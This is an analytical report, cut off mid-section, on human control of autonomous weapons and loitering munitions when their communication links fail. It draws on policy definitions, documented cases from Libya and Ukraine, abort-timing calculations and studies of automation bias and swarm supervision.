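# Human control of autonomous weapons when communication is lost, and weapons that do not stop when the threat ends

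## What is human control of a weapon, and what is lost when the link fails?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces already use such weapons, typically against missiles, radars and warships and usually with a person supervising, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Supervision from a distance needs a link, the two-way connection that carries orders to the weapon and returns images and status to the operator. If the link fails, the weapon may keep acting on information that was correct at launch but is now wrong, including the information that a threat exists.

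Suppose a brigade sends a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target, to attack an enemy radar that has been guiding missiles at the brigade's aircraft. During the flight the communication link drops, and then the radar stops transmitting. Soon afterwards the commander hears that a ceasefire has begun. She wants to call the drone off but cannot reach it. Is the drone still under her control? If it destroys the radar anyway, has anything gone wrong? Both answers depend on definitions, and people who argue about these weapons often use the same words to mean different things.

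### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Discussions usually start with the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy on the subject. It defines an autonomous weapon essentially as above. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets by itself, but it is designed so that an operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank, however exactly the operator describes it.

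Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous, then, depends on who selects the target, regardless of how much flying, tracking or steering the software does. A weapon with last-mile autonomy, meaning software that completes an attack on the operator's chosen target after the link fails, is therefore still semi-autonomous.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in much the same way but emphasizes what the user doesn't know. An autonomous weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activated it can't say in advance exactly which object will trigger it, or when or where. By this definition a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, whereas the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

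The same weapon can fall into more than one of these categories, depending on how it is used. The drone is semi-autonomous if the brigade's operator picked out that one radar, but autonomous if its orders were to attack any radar that transmits from a certain valley. Tactics can matter as much as orders. The Pentagon counts a homing munition that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use it in a way that makes it likely that only the selected target is in the seeker's view.

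Software and procedure can also determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. An Altius can reportedly run an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who only supervises. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drone can therefore work as an autonomous weapon, but its users run it as a semi-autonomous one. If they dropped the approval step, it would become autonomous with the same airframe.

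Just Security also describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected a specific group, and the Pentagon's definition doesn't settle whether that selection still allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one. This is the problem of stale information, which was correct when received but may no longer be true when the weapon acts on it.

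When the link fails, a semi-autonomous weapon keeps the target that a person selected, but that person can no longer withdraw the selection. A supervised weapon loses what distinguishes it from other autonomous weapons, which is a person's ability to step in. The Pentagon still classes it as "operator-supervised", because its definition depends on what the designers provided, even though the weapon has no supervisor while the link is down.

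These definitions may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor feeds and picks targets, as well as the drone that carries out the strike.

### Control and judgment

Classifying a weapon is separate from judging whether anyone has adequate control over it. The most common term for such control is "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that requires people to understand and influence each use of force enough to be held responsible for it. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre trace the phrase to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36.

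The group Article 36 identified a tension in British policy. A defence minister told parliament in March 2013 that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from his ministry described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal so long as the system could properly assess the principles of the law of war. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, so a promise of "human control" without further detail rules out very little.

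It asked instead for meaningful control "over individual attacks", and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been proposed as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

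The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" was soon shortened to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shortened phrase could refer to control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, written with Human Rights Watch in 2016, kept to the stricter reading, under which control over the operation as a whole isn't enough. The difference matters for the commander with the silent radar, because she planned and launched the operation but has no influence over the attack that is about to happen.

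Later versions differ in what they require. Horowitz and Scharre want operators who make informed, conscious decisions, who know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful, and who are properly trained on a properly tested weapon. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 in 2016, starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompted it, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control either. Roff and Moyes then require predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a potential for timely intervention, and accountability.

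All of these versions require a person to decide to attack, to have enough information to judge the attack, and to answer for it. They differ on what must remain possible after launch, which is what a broken link puts in doubt. Neither Article 36's 2013 list nor Horowitz and Scharre's components expressly include a power to stop the weapon after launch. Roff and Moyes do, and they also require a person to start the attack while the information behind it is still relevant. But they accept intervention by "another system, process, or human", and they let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days. So a drone that has lost its link might satisfy the two earlier lists, and if it had a suitable onboard rule for breaking off the attack, it might also satisfy Roff and Moyes. The policy formulations alone therefore don't show that the commander has lost control, though philosophers have offered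 more demanding accounts of it.

People also disagree about what the standard is for. According to Horowitz and Scharre, some treat meaningful human control as a design principle that helps weapons comply with the existing law of war. Others treat it as an additional requirement, so that a weapon without it should be illegal even if all its strikes would otherwise be lawful. Horowitz and Scharre ask the second group to explain what problem the existing law leaves unsolved. The answers they find are that nobody may be accountable when a weapon malfunctions, that moral decisions should stay with moral agents, and that one fault in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets.

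They also insist that any usable definition must fit weapons people already accept. They hold that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. The constraint seems fair, but the pilot example is less reassuring for a loitering munition, because the facts behind the decision have much more time to change during a long wait over the target area.

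The Pentagon instead requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can complete that judgment before launch, whereas control, at least in ordinary speech, suggests a hold that continues afterwards. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, presents the Pentagon directive's requirements as "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels" was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which the weapon operates. On the American phrase alone, the commander exercised her judgment when she launched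 the drone, and losing the link doesn't undo that.

### What travels over the link

The loss of a link is easier to assess when its three functions are considered separately. The link carries orders to the weapon to attack, wait or abort. It sends the weapon's status and view of the scene back to the operator. It is also the route by which news from elsewhere, such as a ceasefire, a surrender or a report of civilians arriving, can affect what the weapon does.

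News is the easiest of these to overlook, because it usually reaches the commander by another channel, such as a radio call from headquarters. It still has to cross the link, as an order or as updated data, before it can affect the drone. When the link fails, the commander knows about the ceasefire but can't pass it on to the drone. The commander also can't see the picture from the drone's camera, which may show a family sheltering beside the radar. Either fact might be enough to stop the attack.

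A link can also fail in only one direction. An operator who can send orders but receives no pictures lacks the information to choose a new target, but she can still call off an attack on the old one, because that requires far less information. If she receives pictures but her orders don't get through, she can watch the attack but can't change or stop it.

Horowitz and Scharre count communications links as part of the weapon system, and the U.S. Department of Defense lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of weapon "failure". Treating a lost link as a failure makes sense for a drone whose operator was supposed to supervise it to the end, but less sense when the plan assumed the link would drop.

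"Lost" also covers several conditions. One is a delayed link, over which everything arrives late. Suppose the pictures take two seconds to reach the operator, she needs three seconds to decide, and her order takes two seconds to travel back. The order takes effect seven seconds after the picture that prompted it was taken. Those seven seconds use up part of the abort window, the period before impact in which an order to stop can still take effect. If a child walks into view less than seven seconds before the window closes, the operator's order will arrive too late.

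An intermittent link works only some of the time. The operator may not know whether her last order arrived, and the picture on her screen may be a minute old with no sign of the delay. When the link is absent, nothing passes in either direction, and the weapon can only follow its lost-link behaviour, which is whatever people programmed it to do when the link fails: continue, wait, return or disarm. The weapon cannot at first distinguish a short gap from a permanent loss, so people must decide in advance how long the link must be silent before the lost-link behaviour begins. A short limit makes the weapon abandon attacks over brief interruptions, while a long one leaves it acting on old orders for longer.

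### When the reason for the attack ends

Whether the drone *should* stop depends on why the radar was a target. Conduct-based targeting means attacking something because of what it is doing, as in self-defence, so the justification for force ends when the conduct does. Status-based targeting means attacking something because it is an enemy military objective, even if it poses no threat at that moment.

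The law of war contains rules of both types. According to the ICRC, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so their protection depends on their conduct. Similarly, a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. Military radars, like tanks and warships, are military objectives "by nature", and their classification is much more stable.

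If the two countries are not at war and the commander's forces may fire only in self-defence, the only justification for attacking the silent radar was its part in guiding missiles. That justification ends once the radar has stopped guiding missiles and no attack is imminent, though a pause of a few seconds might not show that it has stopped. If the two sides are in a continuing armed conflict, the radar is enemy military equipment whether or not it is transmitting, and it may well remain a lawful target even with its power switched off.

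The ICRC stresses that an object stops being a military objective when destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage, which could be true of a radar that its crew has wrecked and abandoned. A ceasefire can also forbid an attack on a radar, even if the radar itself has not changed.

To disengage is to break off an attack or not resume it, either by the weapon's own rule or by human order. Failure to disengage isn't always a malfunction. A drone has malfunctioned if it receives an abort order in time and dives anyway, or if it ignores its own programmed rule to break off when the signal disappears. A drone that dives on a silent radar during a war, under a standing order to destroy that radar, has done what its commander sent it to do, perhaps lawfully. In other cases, every component works and the strike matches the order given at launch, but the reason for that order no longer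 exists.

The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" doesn't resolve such cases. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", but the definition leaves open when the intention counts. The commander intended to hit the radar when she launched the drone, but no longer did when it began its dive.

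## Which weapons already attack without a working link?

Drone crews in Ukraine routinely lose the radio links to their drones, most often because the enemy has jammed them. A jammer broadcasts noise on the radio frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video, until neither gets through. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), which draws on 18 months of visits to Ukrainian units and manufacturers, describes jammers as standard protection for command bunkers and artillery positions.

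Links also fail when nobody interferes with them. Most small drones need a clear line of sight to the pilot or to a relay, so a hill, a building or the curve of the earth can cut the link, often in the last seconds of a dive. Even when the link works, its radio signals can reveal the drone and lead the enemy to the pilot, as TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* explains.

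### From jamming to onboard software

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by sending the pilot's commands and the video through a thin cable that trails behind it, instead of by radio. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In 2025, Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. It relied more on these networks after February 2026, when SpaceX cut off the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops had been using without authorisation.

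Cables and relays protect the link, so a person can still watch the attack and call it off. Ukraine has put more of its effort into onboard software, which makes the link unnecessary for at least part of the flight. This has a clear military advantage, because an enemy can't jam a control link that the drone isn't using or trace it to the operator.

Several kinds of weapon already attack without a link. TWZ points out that Shahed-136 drones, an Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, fly to fixed coordinates with nobody controlling them on the way. Many cruise missiles find their programmed target by comparing the scene below with stored images, and anti-radiation weapons such as the Israeli Harpy have searched for radar signals without an operator for decades. A cheap drone can now also carry software that recognises objects by sight, so it can chase a moving target or look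 for one that nobody has pointed out to it.

The New York Times reported at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control still far outnumbered AI-assisted drones and caused most battlefield wounds. Technicians who worked with AI-assisted drones described them as brittle and less accurate than those flown by a skilled pilot.

### When a person has already picked the target

The best-described case of a drone finishing an attack on its own comes from Borysivka, an occupied village beside the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses there, and Russian jammers had stopped two attempts to hit them with ordinary drones. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

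According to The New York Times, Lipa's navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch that let software fly the drone. The drone lost its signal on the way down, but it kept adjusting its course and speed until it exploded against an outside wall. A second drone streamed video of the impact. The newspaper couldn't establish whether the blast hurt anyone.

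This is good evidence for this subject. The crew described what they did, and there was live video of the hit. Russian engineers who took apart a damaged Bumblebee confirmed that its electronics were high quality. The larger claim, that Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, comes from a manufacturer's pamphlet.

This was last-mile autonomy, and the Bumblebee was still a semi-autonomous weapon because its crew had chosen the warehouse. But if the second drone's video had shown villagers running inside after the signal dropped, Lipa could not have stopped the attack.

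Underdog, a similar product made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, attaches to other manufacturers' drones and completes the final approach once the pilot has locked on to an object. In a trial in a field in western Ukraine, a test pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the windshield, and the pilot took over just before it would have hit. He did this twice, and could take over each time only because his link was working.

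The distance the software can fly alone has also grown. Early versions of Underdog could cover the last 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 the limit was 2,000. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would take 100 seconds to cover 2,000 metres, which is enough time for a car to drive up to a hospital or for the people in it to get out and surrender.

Last-mile autonomy is now common. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units by the end of 2025. Hindustan Times reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted ten times as many successful strikes with AI guidance in September 2026 as at the start of the year. The ministry says that a human decides to use the technology. That is true when a pilot locks on to a target, but the statement doesn't cover what happens if the pilot then wants to stop the attack.

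Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, appears to be another case of this type. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at bombers parked on several air bases. Pilots controlled the drones remotely, but the SBU later said that some had lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Planners had chosen the bombers as targets long before launch, so the software was carrying out a human decision. But the account of the lost signals comes from the service that ran the operation, and it is much less detailed than the account of the Borysivka strike.

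### What happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya?

Claims that a weapon has picked its own human targets go back to the Libyan civil war. In March 2020 the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli launched an offensive against troops loyal to the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later the United Nations (2021) Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. According to the Panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

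The text supports a weaker claim than the one several news outlets took from it, that robots might have hunted people for the first time. The word "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons carried out any particular attack. The text also describes what the Kargu-2 could do without a connection, but doesn't establish that the drones lacked one when they attacked. And the Panel didn't specify whether anyone was killed, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) observed.

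Experts interpret the passage differently. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge in which the drone-warfare analyst Zachary Kallenborn says the Panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepts that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but says nobody necessarily knows whether it did. He also notes that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute the casualties to any one weapon.

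The manufacturer, STM, rejected the story, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet STM's marketing had described onboard machine-learning software that could act against targets including vehicles and people. These statements could both be true, because the software might only follow a person whom an operator has already selected. Kallenborn points out that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether a person or the software is choosing its targets. So only the software settings or mission records could settle the matter, not testimony from people on the ground.

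Soldiers who retreat without surrendering generally remain lawful targets because of their status as soldiers, so even on the strongest reading, the Libyan case doesn't show a weapon attacking after the reason for the attack had ended.

### The V2U and the test near Bakhmut

There is physical evidence that the Russian V2U drone attacks without a working link. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2U drones found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run object-recognition software. In the field, the drones flew through areas where jamming should have stopped them, seemed to select targets independently, and used visual markings to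 stay in groups. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates their combat use to February 2025.

The missing parts are convincing evidence that nobody was steering the V2U, but they don't show that it selects its own targets, since nobody steers a Shahed flying to fixed coordinates either. That claim depends on the onboard computer and on how the drones behaved, and most public information about both comes from the Ukrainian side. Bondar cross-checked her findings against Russian sources, including more than 150 Telegram channels, and "likely" seems about the right word for the claim.

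The New York Times wrote at the end of 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission. Bondar's conclusion may be compatible with that, because people still decide where and when to send a V2U, even if it picks the object it hits.

In June 2026 New Scientist published a claim that Ukraine had tested autonomous attack drones in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made the claim at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, he described a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in which ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode". In this mode, the software searched a set area for targets and attacked what it found.

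The crews had no link during the search. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Ukrainian pilots later checked the area with ordinary drones, and he summed up the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If the account is accurate, people chose the area and the types of object the software would recognise, and the software selected the victims. The only source for the account is a man whose company sells drones. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* notes that there is no video of the attack and that the conclusion came from the later inspection. An inspection can find bodies and a burnt truck, but it can't easily show which weapon was responsible on a stretch of front as violent as Chasiv Yar in 2024.

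The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed the test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), its official position is that Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. A Ukrainian officer, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, told New Scientist that his regiment always keeps an operator in control. But he had no part in the test, and his account of the regiment's current practice doesn't contradict a single experiment two years earlier. Kokhanovskyy says the project went no further because of the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

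It isn't clear how much that ban covers. Dev.ua describes it as concerning attacks on enemy personnel. According to Tom's Hardware, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has since said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in 2026. Both accounts could be true if the ban applies only to attacks on people. But people could appear at a fuel store, and without a link nobody could then call off the attack.

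### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The most serious case so far took place on July 6, 2026, when about six small Russian Molniya aircraft flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

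Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published on August 24. Ukrainian specialists believe the drones were fully autonomous, partly because they carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the group was transmitting by radio. Investigators also found small commercial Nvidia computers inside. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and code listing the kinds of object it was meant to recognise and attack.

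From this the specialists worked out that the process has two steps. An operator programmes the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station. As the drone approaches, its software looks for an object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steers towards it. This differs from what Lipa did in Borysivka because no person looked at the particular tank and decided to hit it.

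Together, the missing antennas and the radio silence make it very likely that no operator had a link. But as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains, a missing antenna wouldn't prove that the drone selected its own target, because the drone could have been following a programmed route. The code distinguishes between these two possibilities. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, likewise cited the missing antenna together with the target categories.

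Outsiders have confirmed the hardware but not the code. New York Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that it made the computer in the photographs. Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. So the most important evidence, what was on that drone's computer, comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. They may well be right, and their findings fit what Bondar had already reported about the V2U, but an independent examination of the code would make the case much stronger.

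Several outlets reported that Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Rzeczpospolita's version includes an important condition, that the findings about the attack hold up. Her report on Russia had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U a few months earlier, but those people may have been wounded rather than killed.

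The drone most likely failed to clear the apartment building and crashed on its way to a target elsewhere, so it would also be too strong to say that the software targeted these three people. An operator with a camera view and a working link might have steered around the building or called off the attack. A drone flying a fixed route without target-recognition software might also have hit the building.

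### Who chose the target, and was there ever a link?

In Borysivka, and in Operation Spiderweb if the SBU's account is right, a person chose the target before the link failed. In the test near Bakhmut and at Zaporizhzhia, people apparently chose only a category of target and a place to search for it. The V2U probably belongs in this second group, as does the Kargu-2 if the drones in Libya attacked without a connection, which is unproven.

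The third kind of case, which overlaps with the other two, is a weapon that its makers or users never intended to have a link during the attack. The Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia and the V2U had no equipment for a link, and the crews near Bakhmut deliberately operated without one. A Shahed flying to coordinates that a person entered has no link either, so the absence of a link does not show who selected the target. But a drone without a link cannot lose it, so nothing can trigger a lost-link behaviour such as turning back. If a ceasefire had begun while the six drones were flying to Zaporizhzhia, the operators could not have recalled them.

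None of these cases alone shows a weapon failing to disengage. That would take evidence that the reason for the attack had ended before impact and that the weapon attacked anyway. There is no sign that Lipa wanted to call off the Bumblebee, and no report that the soldiers near Bakhmut were trying to surrender. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may never have been a lawful target, but that is a different objection.

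## How well can an operator control a weapon over a delayed or broken link?

Even when the link works, delays can use up the whole abort window. Suppose an ambulance pulls up beside the target while a drone is diving towards it. The drone also needs time to turn far enough away to spare the ambulance, so a stop order works only if:

image delay + decision time + transmission time + time to turn away < time to impact

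In an example with invented numbers, impact is due 20 seconds after the ambulance arrives. The picture takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, who takes 8 to decide. The order then takes 2 seconds to reach the drone, which takes 3 to turn away. The total is 15 seconds, with 5 to spare. If the link drops for 6 seconds and delays the picture or the order by that long, the total becomes 21 seconds, and the operator can no longer stop the attack.

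The timing of the outage matters as well as its length. A six-second outage would have no effect if it fell entirely within the eight seconds the operator took to decide and she had already seen what she needed to see.

With the same numbers, the operator has to send her order at least 5 seconds before impact, but the ambulance has to appear at least 15 seconds before impact for her to respond in time. At 20 metres a second, the drone is still 300 metres away at that point, and she can't respond to anything that changes at the target afterwards. News of a ceasefire can arrive later and still leave her time to send the order, because she doesn't have to wait for an image and needs little time to think.

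An operator's hesitation can matter more than the speed of the electronics. In this example, halving both the image delay and the transmission time would save 2 seconds, but an operator who hesitated for 12 seconds instead of 8 would use up 4 of the 5 spare seconds.

### How delay affects the person at the controls

Communication delay makes people worse at remote control. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten volunteers steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while their commands were delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that the volunteers were working harder even at delays too short to make their steering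 measurably worse.

The sample was small and young, so the exact thresholds may not hold for other people or machines. It is more informative that the volunteers coped by slowing down, which a munition in a steep dive usually can't do.

Delay most impairs tasks that need quick reactions. In *ExtremControl* (2026), engineers added delay to a system that makes a humanoid robot copy an operator's movements. The robot's return rate in ping-pong fell from 80% to 20%, while its time to stack cubes rose only from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. These figures are rough because the engineers ran just ten trials of each task, but the gap between the two tasks is large.

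The simulated trials in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) help explain why. Operators who can't tell where the robot currently is overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up, and then correct in the opposite direction. Cutting the delay below about 100 milliseconds brought little further improvement.

In simulations reported in *TEAR* (2026), longer delays mainly slowed remote handling tasks. Moderate message loss had little effect on success, but severe loss made operators fail more often and could leave the robot acting on outdated commands.

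A pilot who steers a drone by hand into a moving vehicle is doing something like the ping-pong task, and half a second of delay could easily spoil the attack. A stop order is a single command, and in the example above the same delay would use up only a tenth of the spare time. Whether the order gets through at all matters more. If a link loses half of its messages at random and the control station sends the order five times, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 32. But a jammer or a hill can block all five, and repeating the order doesn't help until the obstruction ends.

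### Will the operator decide to stop?

An operator who could stop an attack in time may not try to, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than its reliability justifies. This bias can lead people either to act on a machine's bad advice or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested the first form on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst. After that, they could keep or change their answer.

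In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for a group of 702 young members of the public who had attended university. Both percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it. In a statistical model that covered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

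The comparison group came from an earlier and much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, which may partly explain why they did better, but neither experiment can show that West Point's training caused the difference.

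People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. They also report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust. The totals behind it roughly match all the easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with.

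For stop orders, the second form of automation bias matters more. The operator has to notice the ambulance herself, because the software has probably not flagged anything wrong. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure this kind of failure, because their participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. But Horowitz and Kahn note that a habit of defaulting to automated settings contributed to the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003. A bad link could make this bias worse, because an operator looking at a frozen picture has less evidence for overruling the software.

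### One operator and many drones

The calculations so far assume the operator is watching one drone, but armed forces hope one person can supervise dozens or even hundreds. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour.

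Accuracy barely changed when a swarm was two drones larger or smaller than the one before. When the swarm grew by eight or more, accuracy fell, and some participants said they felt stressed or panicked. An operator might face a similar jump if the link to a whole group of drones came back after an outage. But the participants were members of the public watching coloured shapes, so the test is only weak evidence about trained crews.

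The field trials of OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, were far more realistic. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two commanders at the final trial, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They worked in shifts, each using a virtual-reality headset to direct a swarm of ground and air robots through a mock town. The robots looked for coded tags that stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives.

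Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. Of their 12,181 estimates of the commanders' workload, which were based partly on body sensors, only 3.2% reached the level of overload. The commanders were rarely overloaded because they didn't steer individual vehicles. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares them to a quarterback who picks a play and adjusts it, while the software works out what each robot does.

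Adams also says that overload lasted three to five minutes at a time, typically in very stressful situations such as a day of high winds. That is short compared with a mission of about three hours, but 9 to 15 times as long as the 20 seconds in the ambulance example. An attack is also more likely to need stopping when something has already gone wrong.

The commanders' interface assumed "reliable, low latency data links", but vehicles periodically lost contact because they needed a clear line of sight to a base station. A rival team from the defence company Northrop Grumman had its vehicles communicate directly with one another instead. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user of this system controlled 174 vehicles at the same trial.

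These results show that one person can keep a large swarm working on its mission, even with patchy communications. Noticing that one drone is about to hit the wrong thing is a different job. Taranta and colleagues explain a standard measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can handle:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a patrolling drone can fly alone for 72 seconds and then needs 8 seconds of attention, one operator can handle ten drones.

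An operator can control fewer drones once they are diving. In the ambulance example, she has 5 seconds to spare and needs 8 seconds to decide. Treating the spare time as the neglect time gives a fan-out of about 1.6, which in practice means one drone. If ambulances appeared beside two targets at once, she would finish deciding about the second 18 seconds after they arrived, and her order would reach the drone at the moment of impact. A single order to stop the whole group would avoid the queue, but it would also call off attacks she had no reason to stop.

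### Control "up to the last moment"

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examined 24 loitering munitions using public sources. Manufacturers advertise most such weapons as having an operator who authorises each strike, watches through a two-way datalink and a ground control station, and can abort if conditions change. Aborting therefore depends on the datalink, which jamming or terrain may cut.

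One of the strongest claims about operator control comes from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the Harpy and several related weapons. Lappin quotes the company in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* as saying that the Mini Harpy gives operators "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". The weapon has a range of 100 kilometres and can stay in the air for two hours.

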